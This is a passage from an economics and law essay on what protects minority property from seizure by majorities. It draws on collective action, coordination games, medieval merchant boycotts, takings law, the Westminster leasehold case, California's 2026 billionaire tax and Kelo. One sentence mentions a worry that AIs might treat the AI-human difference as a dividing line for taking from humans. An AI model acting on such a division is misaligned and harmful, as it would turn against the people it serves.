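The owners in these models know exactly how strong everyone is, so they can work out who would be next. Real onlookers have to guess, and many may decide that it will not be anyone like them. The precedent argument is weakest here, because it depends on people seeing the victim's loss as a warning about their own property. Takers can treat one group's loss as no threat to anyone else when a dividing line, meaning a visible difference, separates that group from the rest. The dividing line can be religion, race, nationality,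 distance or an accusation of treason.

A homeowner in Ohio with average wealth might think that if Americans generally stopped respecting property, she would have a 5 percent chance of losing everything. If she is 95 percent sure that the seizures will stop with Alaska, her added risk is 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. That is half the risk that would cancel her $2,900 gain, so she comes out ahead. If she is only 90 percent sure, she roughly breaks even. If she is 80 percent sure, her expected loss is about twice her gain.

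How safe an owner outside the targeted group feels should depend partly on how easily the takers could expand that group. A government that strips everyone worth more than $1 billion can lower the threshold to $100 million the next year, so a man with $200 million has good reason to worry. If it instead strips people born in a particular foreign country, and he was born elsewhere, he has less to worry about, because getting richer cannot make him a target.

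People who see even a narrow seizure learn that others are possible. If Alaska lost its property, everyone would know that 38 legislatures could agree to rob a state and that the army would go along with it, which nobody knows for certain now. People in Wyoming, which has even fewer inhabitants than Alaska, would have reason to fear that their state could be next.

Assadi points out that most divisions between people, even natural ones, do not lead to war. He is answering the worry that AIs might treat the difference between AIs and humans as a dividing line, but the point also applies to divisions among humans. Americans differ by region, religion, language and race, and someone who is safe under one division may be a target under another. A majority that has profited from seizing one group's property might look for another group to target. This gives people a reason to defend victims who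 are unlike them, but only if they consider divisions that nobody has used yet.

A seizure can also alarm other groups like the victims without making people in the group that takes the property fear being next. Under President Andrew Jackson, the US government stripped the Cherokees and other tribes of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma, although it had signed treaties with them. Assadi argues that this made other tribes take American offers less seriously and worsened the Indian Wars. If so, the precedent also hurt Americans through later fighting. But white farmers had little reason to fear that the government would take their own farms next, so this fear was unlikely to make them oppose the removals.

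People who watch a group take from others can misjudge whom it will target next. Martin Niemöller was a German Lutheran pastor, known for a poem about people who stay silent while a government comes for one group after another. By Assadi's account, he first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed that his fellow Christians were safe, but the regime went by ancestry. Assadi says Niemöller concluded that people should avoid violating the rights of others in order to protect themselves.

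Niemöller's experience shows that a bystander can misjudge whom a regime will target, but it is much weaker evidence that fear of being next prevents seizures. The precedent argument requires people to be afraid before the first seizure, and Niemöller began to object only after the regime had moved on to people he knew. He may also have been defending his parishioners out of loyalty or duty rather than fear for himself. His story is famous partly because the regime did eventually turn on him, whereas Germans who kept quiet and were left alone had no such story to tell.

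## Organising to seize and organising to resist

A bystander who correctly foresees that he will be next still cannot stop a government unless other people act with him. The takers need allies too, and they must also agree on how to share what they take. The difficulty of organising can therefore protect an owner or endanger him, depending on whether the takers or the victims and their sympathisers are better organised.

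### Recruiting the takers

In an earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue aims that all their members share. Each member bears the full burden of whatever he contributes but gets only a small part of the benefit, which he gets even if he contributes nothing. He therefore does best by free riding, which means leaving the work to others.

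Suppose a woman in Ohio could spend a month campaigning for the seizure of Alaska and lose $5,000 in wages. If the campaign succeeds, she gets her $2,900 whether or not she helped. Even if her work raised the chance of success by one in ten thousand, which is very generous, it would be worth 29 cents to her. An Alaskan with $1.35 million to lose has over 460 times as much at stake, but the same effect on the outcome would be worth only $135 to him, so he might free ride as well. It would be worth $100,000 to a company with $1 billion of oil wells there.

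Takers can overcome free riding by giving the loot only to people who take part, as commanders did when they paid soldiers in plunder. Resisters can't easily do this, because overthrowing a ruler who robs people also benefits those who took no part. Free riding therefore hinders an army much less than it hinders a popular campaign or the army's victims.

Recruiting is also dangerous if the plan is illegal. Suppose that each person a plotter approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting him, independently of the others. The plotter then has a 90 percent chance of approaching ten people safely, but only a 37 percent chance with a hundred and a 5 percent chance with three hundred. The risk of being reported protects owners from conspiracies but not from legislation, because a senator who wants to confiscate fortunes can recruit openly, as Sanders did with his plan for AI companies.

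### Dividing the loot

Suppose that Al, Beth and Cal have 90 to divide, and any two of them can outvote the third.

| Proposal | Al | Beth | Cal | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| Al's proposal | 45 | 45 | 0 | Al and Beth |
| Cal's proposal | 0 | 60 | 30 | Beth and Cal |
| Al's next proposal | 45 | 0 | 45 | Al and Cal |
| Beth's proposal | 60 | 30 | 0 | Al and Beth |

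Three people who divide property by majority vote can keep redividing it forever, because any division gives something to at least one of them, and the other two can always vote to split his share between themselves. Voters who always take the better offer will never stop, but those who look ahead may decide to, as the two rich owners do in the majority pillage game.

A voter who joins a seizure for a promised 45 therefore can't count on getting it. If each pair is equally likely to hold the majority when the voting stops, and splits the money evenly, he has a two-thirds chance of getting 45, which averages 30. The owner can also use this instability to defend himself. If the 90 belongs to Cal, and Al and Beth are about to take it, Cal can offer Al 50 to change sides and still keep 40. But this won't protect Cal for long, because Beth can then make Al a better offer.

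A leader can end the bargaining by dividing the loot himself, but then his followers have to trust him to pay them. Myerson (2008) treats the temptation to deny past supporters what they are owed as a central problem in politics (*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*). Once a leader has won, he may no longer need the men who fought for him, and men who foresee this are hard to recruit. He could recruit more of them by letting them meet, so that they can act together to remove him if he cheats any one of them. A gang whose leader is held to his promises in this way is more dangerous to outsiders.

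### Why poor majorities leave the rich their money

In the nineteenth century, conservatives who feared democracy and socialists who welcomed it both expected poor voters to tax away the wealth of the rich. *Why the poor don't soak the rich* (Shapiro, 2002) finds no systematic relationship between democracy and redistribution to the poor. For example, inequality in the United States rose sharply between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, although Congress had passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and the voting age had fallen to eighteen in 1971.

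In *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich* (1998), the economist John Roemer offers an explanation that depends on how elections combine issues. He models two parties, Labour for the poor and the Christian Democrats for the rich. If tax is the only issue and taxes do not discourage work, Labour proposes a tax rate of 100 percent, which would leave everyone with the average income.

Now suppose voters also care about religion. If the average income is 50, a devout worker who earns 30 would gain 20 from a 100 percent tax. But neither party offers both high taxes and a religious government, so she votes for the Christian Democrats if she would give up more than 20 to avoid a secular government.

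When religion matters most, both parties have to move close to the middle view on religion to have a chance of winning. The people who hold that view then see little difference between the parties on religion, so taxes can decide their votes. If they earn 60 on average, a 100 percent tax would cost them an average of 10 each, and Labour lowers its rate to win them over because they decide the election. Losing some of the devout poor would not by itself explain the lower rate, since Labour may gain some of the secular rich. Roemer shows that the rate may fall to zero even when most of the population would prefer 100 percent.

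This protects the rich only if the voters in the middle on religion are richer than average. If they earned 40, competition for their votes would push both parties, including the party of the rich, towards higher taxes.

Roemer and Lee (2004), in *Racism and Redistribution in the United States*, estimated the size of such effects by fitting a model to American data for 1976–1992, with race as the second issue. They calculated that if voters had not been racist, the parties would have proposed an income tax rate 11 to 18 percentage points higher. About half of the difference came from voters who wanted more redistribution but chose the Republicans for their position on race, and the rest from voters who opposed payments to minorities they considered undeserving.

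These figures depend on the model being right about how parties compete, and Roemer and Lee computed standard errors in only a few simple cases. Even if the figures are correct, combining the two issues lowered the tax rate by only about six to nine points, so American taxes would still have been far below 100 percent without it. Other factors must therefore provide most of the protection that keeps the rich from losing everything. One example is lost production, which Roemer's simplest case leaves out.

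*Democratic Redistribution and Rule of the Majority*, by Corneo and Neher, also gives some evidence that the combination of issues matters. It studies cases where redistribution differs from what the middle voter wants, and concludes that the combination of redistribution with issues of values and rights can explain the difference, while low turnout among the poor cannot.

Shapiro doubts that poor voters are eager to take from the rich. He questions whether people know where they stand in the income distribution, and whether the poor compare themselves with the wealthy when judging what is fair. If he is right, the rich may be safe because the majority has never tried to organise against them. Their position could be less secure than it looks, since a persuasive politician might change what poor voters want without first solving any coordination problem.

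### When a bystander should resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In Weingast's game, a ruler can rob either of two groups and get away with it unless both resist.

Suppose a group of farmers and a group of townspeople each own 10, and the ruler tries to take 4 from the farmers. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the farmers keep the 4.

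| Who resists | Farmers end with | Townspeople end with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 10 |
| Only the farmers | 5 | 10 |
| Only the townspeople | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

The farmers would like everyone to resist. But whatever the farmers do, the townspeople end up with 10 if they stay at home and 9 if they resist. The farmers expect the townspeople to stay at home, so the farmers give in. The ruler can make sure the townspeople stay at home by giving them some of the loot.

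The townspeople have a better reason to help if the ruler will be there next year. Suppose that if they stand aside now, neither group will ever help the other again, and the ruler will take 4 from one of them every year from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 36 today. If the townspeople expect to be the victims half the time, standing aside saves them 1 now but loses them 18 on average. They should help if they expect to be the victims in more than one year out of 36, but not if a dividing line makes them confident that the ruler will only ever rob farmers.

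Even townspeople who fear the ruler will stay at home if they think the farmers would never help them in return. Two countries with the same property and the same army can therefore end up with very different rulers, depending on what citizens expect of each other. The farmers also need some confidence that help will come. They get 9 if they resist with help, 5 if they resist alone and 6 if they give in, so they should resist only if the chance of help is above 25 percent.

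Groups often disagree about what counts as robbery, so it is hard for each to be confident that the other will resist. The ruler will call a seizure a tax or a fine, and the townspeople may agree with him. If both groups have settled on a rule beforehand, it can serve as a focal point, meaning an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. "No new taxes without a vote of the assembly" works better than "No unfair taxes", because anyone can find out whether the assembly voted, while the groups may still be arguing about fairness after the ruler has collected the money. Weingast thinks that differences between citizens make it hard for them to settle on a rule without someone to organise them.

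Experiments by Cason and Mui suggest that communication helps to deter leaders from taking from their subordinates. Participants played repeated games in which a leader could divide the subordinates and take from them. When groups rather than individuals made each decision, subordinates resisted no more often and leaders tried to take from them just as often.

### Why one merchant's boycott fails

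In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. A crowd of English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put six of them in the stocks, and took their money, goods and silver cups. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif, 2006) uses this case to show how exposed foreign traders were in medieval Europe. Rulers knew that such attacks kept merchants away, and Edward I complained about this in 1283.

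A merchant who was robbed could refuse to come back, and the town would lose the tolls he paid. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, explain why this threat was too weak to deter robbery once a town had plenty of trade.

Suppose that x merchants visit a town each year and that their goods are worth

2x − x²/100

in total. This reaches its maximum of 100 when 100 merchants come, because by then another merchant would only take business from the rest. The town keeps 15 percent of the value of trade after its expenses, and its discount factor is 0.9. Losing one unit of trade a year, from next year on, therefore costs it 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 today. With 100 merchants in town, each has goods worth 1, which the town could seize.

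| Merchants robbed | Value seized | Cost if only the victims stay away | Cost if all 100 stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 135 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 135 |
| 50 | 50 | 34 | 135 |
| 100 | 100 | 135 | 135 |

If one victim stays away, the other 99 merchants take over nearly all of his business, so the town loses very little. Even if he persuades five friends to stay away with him, the town loses only about 0.5. The town does best by robbing 37 of the 100 merchants if only the victims boycott, and by robbing nobody if everyone does.

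The result depends on what the town gains from mistreating a merchant. In the model of Greif and colleagues, the town saves the cost of protecting him. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) show in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that if the town saves only the extra cost of protecting one more merchant, his own threat to stay away can be enough to deter it. But they agree that this threat fails when the town takes his goods, as in the example.

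A general boycott is also hard to keep up, because each merchant who leaves makes the remaining ones more valuable. When only 41 merchants are left, each has goods worth 1.59 instead of 1. The town would lose slightly more by driving one of them away than it would gain by robbing him, so he can trade there safely. If 41 merchants keep coming, a boycott costs the town 47 instead of 135. That is enough to stop it from robbing as many as forty merchants, but not sixty.

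Guilds, the associations that merchants formed in their home towns, could punish members who broke a boycott. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, or put his wool in their ships. Von der Fehr and Harbord think guilds may not have needed such threats. They note that merchants boycotted towns that refused to pay compensation, and show that each merchant can then have his own reasons to stay away until the town pays.

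### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants had a trading office, called a Kontor, in the Flemish town of Bruges. The town repeatedly broke its promises to them, and in 1280 they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, together with most other foreign merchants. After two years Bruges offered new terms and the merchants returned. According to Greif, the town then respected the rights of the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The Italians and Spaniards had strong organisations, whereas the Kontor had authority only over Germans in Bruges, so it could not punish a merchant who stayed in Lübeck and sold to Bruges during a boycott.

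The German towns soon became better at acting together. In 1284 they imposed an embargo on Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners. Bruges gave in, and Greif says it kept its promises this time and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years.

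Around 1350 Bruges refused to compensate German merchants for their losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. The German towns, now in a league called the Hansa, declared another embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to divide them by offering trading privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, but Kampen, which did not belong to the Hansa, accepted. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* reports that grain became scarce in Bruges, and that by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands.

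*Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2003) argues that economists have judged the guilds far too favourably. Most guilds never traded abroad, and rulers gave them local monopolies in return for money. Rival guilds also attacked each other and seldom joined each other's boycotts. When Pisa's merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137 because the ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Even in 1358, smugglers from inside and outside the Hansa weakened the embargo of Bruges.

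These are strong objections to the idea that guilds arose to protect property abroad, but weaker ones to the idea that merchants who could organise a boycott were safer, since the Hansa won despite the smugglers. The years after 1282 are probably better evidence for this second idea than the victory of 1360, which was partly about compensation and privileges. In those years Bruges dealt with several groups of foreigners at once and cheated the worst organised group. But it may also have treated the Italians better because their trade was worth more.

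An embargo could also win a promise that proved worthless. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, seized the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised to repay them and treat them well. The merchants hurried back, but robbers killed many of them and took or destroyed goods worth 200,000 lire.

### Organised takers and scattered owners

The difficulty of coordination protects owners least when the takers are already organised and the victims are not. A state has soldiers, tax collectors and a chain of command, so it does not have to recruit people for each seizure, and it can dismiss those who refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that officials still have a coordination problem when the government tells them to violate people's rights, because what each does depends on what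 he expects the others to do. An official may lose his job by refusing if most of his colleagues obey, but obeying is riskier if he expects most of them to refuse. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known laws can help officials predict each other's behaviour.

Owners who live far apart and have no organisation can still act alone, for example by hiding goods or moving away. The Russian peasants who sowed less grain did not need to coordinate. Sowing less made the requisitions less profitable but could not stop them. Alaskans could do more because they already have a governor, a legislature and two senators to speak for them, whereas an unpopular minority spread thinly across the country has none of these.

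A ruler who wants trade may help his potential victims organise. Greif notes that medieval rulers let foreign merchants hold assemblies and elect their own consuls, even when the merchants had no power to demand these rights. The merchants could then punish the ruler if he robbed them, so they were more willing to come. A ruler who plans to take everything has good reason to ban such assemblies first.

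## How law limits taking from individuals and towns

The people who would gain from a seizure often control the laws against it. The other 49 states, for example, could change the laws against seizing what Alaskans own. Those laws may still protect Alaskans by slowing a seizure, committing voters in advance, or giving people a shared rule about when to resist.

Delay protects owners when the wish to seize their property comes and goes. Suppose that each year there is an independent one-in-five chance that voters are angry enough at oil companies to confiscate their wells. If a single vote is enough, the companies have a 49 percent chance of losing their wells within three years. If the law requires the same vote three years in a row, the chance falls to 0.8 percent. Owners can also use the time to campaign or move away. But delay does not stop people who keep wanting the property. British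 tenants began demanding a right to buy out their landlords in about 1880, and Parliament gave it to them in 1967.

A law binds a majority when that majority cannot repeal it alone. Any thirteen states can block an amendment to the US constitution, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 percent of the population. Small states such as Wyoming, which have the most reason to fear being the next target, can therefore veto an amendment together. But constitutional protections work only while officials obey them. The United States removed the Cherokee even though its constitution already protected property.

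A law can also be a focal point. In Weingast's game, citizens can stop a ruler only if they agree on what counts as going too far. A law that requires the government to pay owners for what it takes gives citizens a fairly good test, because people who disagree about whether a new road is worth building can still find out whether the owner was paid.

### The takings clause and bills of attainder

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Judges apply this rule, known as the takings clause, to states and towns as well as the federal government. They usually set just compensation at the market price, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

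Having to pay the market price removes most of the profit from seizure. If the other 49 states had to pay Alaskans $1 trillion for property worth $1 trillion, each American would get a share worth about $2,900 and pay about that much for it. A government can still gain by taking land it can put to a much better use, such as the land under the last few houses in the way of a railway.

An owner can lose a lot even when she gets the market price. Suppose a woman's house would sell for $150,000, but she has lived there all her life and would not leave for less than $250,000. If the land is worth $200,000 to the town, the town can take it, pay her $150,000 and gain $50,000. She loses $100,000 by her own valuation, so together they lose $50,000.

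The clause also gives little protection against taxes, because courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. A state that took 5 percent of a man's shares would have to pay him for them, but it can usually collect the same value as a tax and pay him nothing.

A bill of attainder is a law that punishes named people, or an easily identifiable group, without a trial. English parliaments used such bills to condemn traitors, who then forfeited their land. The US constitution bars Congress and the states from passing them. Legislators who want to ruin one hated billionaire must therefore have him convicted in court or write a general rule, which would probably hit other billionaires too and give them a reason to defend him.

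The ban on bills of attainder covers only punishment. In 1974 Congress passed a law that named former President Richard Nixon and took control of his papers and tapes. The Supreme Court decided in 1977 that the law was not a bill of attainder, because Congress wanted to preserve the records rather than punish him. But another court later held that the government had to pay for them, and his estate received $18 million in 2000.

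### When a government should pay

In 1967 the law professor Frank Michelman proposed a test for when a government should compensate the people it harms. In his test, G is what the winners gain from a measure minus what the losers lose, and S is the cost of settling compensation, including the appraisers, lawyers and time needed to work out who lost what. S excludes the compensation itself, because that only moves money from some people to others.

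The demoralisation cost of not paying, D, includes the distress that uncompensated losers and their sympathisers feel. It also includes the work and investment that people give up because they have already lost out or fear they will be next. D is therefore broader than precedent cost, which leaves out the victims' own distress.

If G is smaller than both S and D, the government should drop the measure. Otherwise it should go ahead, and pay if S is smaller than D.

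| Measure | G | S | D | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A road through one family's house | $300,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 | Build it and pay the family |
| A height limit on 20,000 buildings | $5 million | $20 million | $1 million | Impose it and pay nobody |
| A park on 200 plots with disputed titles | $300,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | Drop it |

In the first case, the road is worth $1 million to the town and the house is worth $700,000. Building the road would produce a net gain of $250,000 if the town paid the family, but a net loss of $100,000 if it did not. The height limit costs each owner only $200, while appraising each building would cost $1,000. Most owners will not feel very wronged, since the rule also keeps their neighbours from blocking their light. The park would do more harm than good whether or not the town paid.

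Seizing Alaska fails this test immediately. The other Americans would gain at most what the Alaskans lost, so G would be zero or less.

A selfish majority would use different figures, because it would not count the victims' losses. In the road example, the town gains $1 million from the road if it refuses to pay the family, but only $250,000 if it pays. Refusing saves it $750,000, which is much more than the whole of D, and part of D falls on the family anyway. The town would therefore rob the family unless a law made it pay.

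Nobody can measure D very well, so a government that doesn't want to pay can claim that D is small. But a law that promises compensation probably makes D larger, because people who bought houses relying on the promise would be angrier and more frightened if the government broke it.

### The Duke of Westminster's houses

European countries have a more flexible rule. Under Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by its law, though it remains free to collect taxes. The article does not mention compensation, but in *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, though not necessarily the full market price. One of the judges, Thór Vilhjálmsson,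 voted with his colleagues but thought the article gave owners no right to compensation.

The case concerned Belgravia, a wealthy part of London where the Duke of Westminster's family had developed an estate of about 2,000 houses. Many residents held long leases. They typically paid a large sum at the start and a low rent afterwards, and they also paid for repairs. When the lease ran out, the house went back to the landlord. The Leasehold Reform Act 1967 let tenants buy the freehold (outright ownership) even if the landlord did not want to sell. For less valuable houses, the price roughly covered the land but not the building, because the government thought the tenants and their predecessors had already paid for the building.

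Between 1979 and 1983, tenants bought about 80 of the estate's houses in this way. The Duke and his fellow trustees valued the freeholds at between £44,000 and £225,000 each, but received between £2,500 and £111,000. They claimed to have lost £2.5 million, or about £32,000 a house. One tenant, who had paid £9,000 for his lease, bought the freehold for 28 percent of the trustees' valuation and sold it less than a year later at a profit of £116,000.

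The trustees argued that Parliament had taken property from some private people and given it to others, and that the Labour government had done it to win votes. Long leaseholders lived in about 1.25 million homes, so many votes were at stake. The judges ruled against the trustees. They agreed that a state may not take property merely to benefit a private person, but held that Parliament could transfer property to correct what it saw as an injustice. They said they would accept Parliament's view of the public interest unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

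The judgment gives a popular government wide freedom to take from an unpopular owner. It still protects the owner somewhat, because a law that transferred both land and building for nothing would have been much harder to defend. The Duke's family also kept most of its estate. By the time of the case, tenants had bought about 215 of the houses, and the trustees expected them to buy another 500 to 800.

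The 1967 Act did not let tenants buy the most valuable 1 or 2 percent of long-leasehold houses. In 1974 a Conservative government let them buy some of these too, but at a better price for the landlords. Parliament changed the terms again in 2024, and investment funds and other freeholders challenged the reform. Holgate and Foxton (2025) returned to the James case in their judgment, *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State*.

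The trustees had also argued that they were owed the compensation that international law requires for foreigners. The Court held that those rules do not cover a state's own citizens, so Britain might have owed a foreign landlord more than a British one. Foreigners have governments that can retaliate on their behalf, which may explain why the law protects them more, even though one would expect a majority to treat them worse.

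### California's billionaires

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax that would have taken 5 percent of the wealth of about 200 people without compensation. A healthcare workers' union had put it on the ballot. According to the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, it would have applied to anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The tax excluded most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and 90 percent of the revenue had to go to health care.

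The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, or about $2,500 for each of California's 39 million people. That is not much less than each American would get from seizing Alaska. The tax would have left the billionaires with 95 percent of their fortunes and full control of their companies, so it was closer to an ordinary tax than the Sanders plan was.

The union filed its proposal only 77 days before the residency date, but at least six billionaires announced that they had left before that date, including Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, which is critical of the tax, puts their combined wealth at about $536 billion, or nearly 30 percent of what the state had hoped to tax. If courts had accepted their moves, they would have avoided nearly $27 billion in tax. Supporters doubted that anyone could really change residence so quickly. Bove (2026),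 in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years*, reports that the number of billionaires in the state still rose from 239 in January to 253 in May, although rising share prices could have created new billionaires faster than others left.

California faced the same choice as Olson's stationary bandit, because a billionaire who leaves stops paying income tax. Researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research found that billionaires paid the state $4.1 billion in income tax in a year. If all of them left, the state would take about 25 years to lose $100 billion in income tax. This estimate leaves out interest and growth, which have opposite effects on the result. The table assumes that interest is 5 percent and that nobody replaces the people who leave.

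| Share of billionaires' income tax lost | Value today if it would have stayed flat | Value today if it would have grown by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $21 billion | $51 billion |
| One half | $41 billion | $103 billion |
| All | $82 billion | $205 billion |

If the tax raised $100 billion, the state would lose money overall only if about half of this income tax disappeared and it would otherwise have kept growing. The Hoover Institution expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion, and then losing a quarter of a growing income tax would be enough to cause an overall loss. California's Legislative Analyst predicted tens of billions in revenue and a loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. That is roughly the first row of the table or better, so on those figures the tax could easily have raised more than it lost.

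Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The $378 million billionaires spent was less than half a percent of what the union hoped to collect, so it was a good investment if it changed the result. Olson's theory helps explain how a few hundred people with a great deal to lose could outspend millions who each had little to gain.

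The opponents also appealed to voters' fear of being taxed next. The Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* describes advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. The claim had some basis, because two thirds of the legislature could have lowered the $1 billion threshold or made the tax permanent. But voters also heard Governor Gavin Newsom and the teachers' union say the tax would be bad for the state's budget, so it is hard to know how much the fear mattered. About 47 percent still voted for the tax.

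On the same day, Californians passed Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets and other personal property. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) put its support at just over 51 percent. State legislators cannot override the ban, but it hardly constrains voters. The San Francisco lawyer Robert Perlmutter pointed out that they could repeal it and impose a wealth tax in a single amendment. The union has talked of trying again in 2028, so Proposition 42 may mainly delay a tax on the billionaires.

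Californians were willing to tax the rich in other ways. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*, they voted to indefinitely extend higher taxes on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington state kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million. Many people may find a tax on what someone owns more threatening than a tax on what he earns.

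### Villages and neighbourhoods

A government that clears a whole neighbourhood can pay every owner the market price and still leave people much worse off. The price of a house does not include the value its residents place on having friends next door and a church down the street, and they cannot buy these elsewhere.

Capel Celyn was a Welsh-speaking village in north Wales. In the 1950s the English city of Liverpool wanted to dam the valley and use the water for its homes and industry. The city got Parliament to pass a special law in 1957 instead of seeking permission from Welsh local authorities. No Welsh MP voted for it. The water covered the village in 1965, and 48 of the valley's 67 residents lost their homes. Liverpool paid for the land and buildings, but the village also lost its school and chapel. The city apologised in 2005.

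Wales had about 5 percent of Britain's population, a slightly larger share than the thirteen smallest American states have of theirs. Those states can together block a constitutional amendment, but the Welsh MPs had no such power and were outvoted. The anger lasted, and many people say the flooding strengthened Welsh nationalism. Other towns still got water from Wales, so it is hard to argue that the precedent did Liverpool much harm.

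Detroit cleared a far larger area in 1981, a neighbourhood called Poletown. General Motors wanted a site for a new car factory, and the city was desperate for jobs. About 3,400 to 4,200 people had to leave, depending on the count. The owners got compensation. Detroit spent more than $200 million on buying and preparing the land and sold it to General Motors for about $8 million. The company had promised around 6,000 jobs, but the factory never provided that many.

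The Michigan Supreme Court allowed the seizure because it considered new jobs a public benefit. It reversed itself in a different case in 2004, 23 years too late for Poletown, and held that a city could not take land just because a private company would use it more profitably.

The US Supreme Court took the opposite view a year later. In 1998 the drug company Pfizer had announced a research centre in New London, Connecticut. The city then decided to redevelop the nearby Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, hoping for more than 1,000 jobs. The Day's *Fort Trumbull neighborhood remains vacant a decade after city took land* (2015) reports that the state committed over $70 million to the area. Most owners sold, but nine, including Susette Kelo, refused to sell their 15 properties.

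In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five of the nine justices held that economic development was a public use, even if a private developer ended up with the land. One of the five added in a concurring opinion that a city still could not take property merely to favour a particular company. The dissenters replied that nearly all property could now be seized, since almost any house could be replaced by something that yields more tax.

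The owners who held out received more than the law required. *Fort Trumbull Saga Ends On Costly Note* (Mann, 2006) reports that the city and state paid the last six occupants more than $4.1 million for 12 properties. This was over twice their appraised value in 2000, although house prices had risen a lot since then.

The city gained very little from the seizure. The developer could not raise the money to build, and in 2009 Pfizer announced it would close the research centre. The Associated Press' *Was Pfizer Land Battle Necessary* (2009) reported that the seized land was still undeveloped and about 1,500 jobs were moving to the next town. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the owners, says the public spent more than $80 million and the land stayed vacant for nearly twenty years. In 2022 a developer was building flats and a hotel there.

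CBS News reports that forty states quickly passed new protections for property owners after Kelo. The legal scholar Ilya Somin has argued that many of these laws changed little, because cities could still take property by declaring it blighted. But legislators clearly felt they had to act, even though the case involved only nine owners, who had received compensation.

This is probably better evidence for the fear of being next than anything in Assadi's account of Alaska. Millions of Americans owned modest houses and could easily imagine a city wanting their land for offices. The Duke of Westminster's losses caused no similar alarm in Britain, where few voters could imagine themselves in his position. Poletown is harder to explain, because its residents were also ordinary homeowners and far more of them lost their homes, yet no wave of state laws followed. One difference may be that by 2005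 the owners had a national organisation to publicise their case.

### Who pays when nobody can make them

Governments in Britain and the United States regularly take property with compensation, usually for roads, railways and pipelines, and they take part of nearly everyone's income in tax. They seldom take everything someone owns without paying for it. When they do, they usually call the owner a criminal or an enemy, or the owner belongs to a minority whom most voters do not regard as equals.

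Countries with reliable courts tend to have organised owners, free elections and investors who can easily leave. Any of these might protect property without a takings clause, so the law may not be the reason seizures are rare.

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. During the Second World War, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation, but Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the debt retroactively. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1952 that the takings clause did not entitle American oil companies to compensation for depots in Manila that the US Army had also destroyed to keep them from the Japanese.

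Yet Parliament rarely denies owners compensation. It could legally have given Liverpool the valley for nothing, and Welsh MPs had too few votes to stop it. MPs still made the city pay, perhaps because landowners elsewhere would otherwise have been alarmed, or because most MPs thought it wrong to take people's farms without paying for them.

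## Moral restraint and how to tell it from self-interest

Many retired people own houses and savings, and few could fight off a younger neighbour. The neighbour may leave them alone because she is kind, because she obeys the law whatever it says, or because she will be old one day and doesn't want anyone to get used to robbing the old. We can't tell which motive is responsible just from seeing that people's houses are left alone, however many cases we count. The same is true of left-handed people, whom nobody plunders.

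The motives lead to different conduct only in unusual situations.

| Situation | If she is kind | If she obeys the law | If she fears a precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Leaves the house alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| The law now lets her take it | Leaves it alone | May take it | Leaves it alone |
| Nobody would ever find out | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Takes it |
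| She despises the owner | May take it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, unless a dividing line reassures her |

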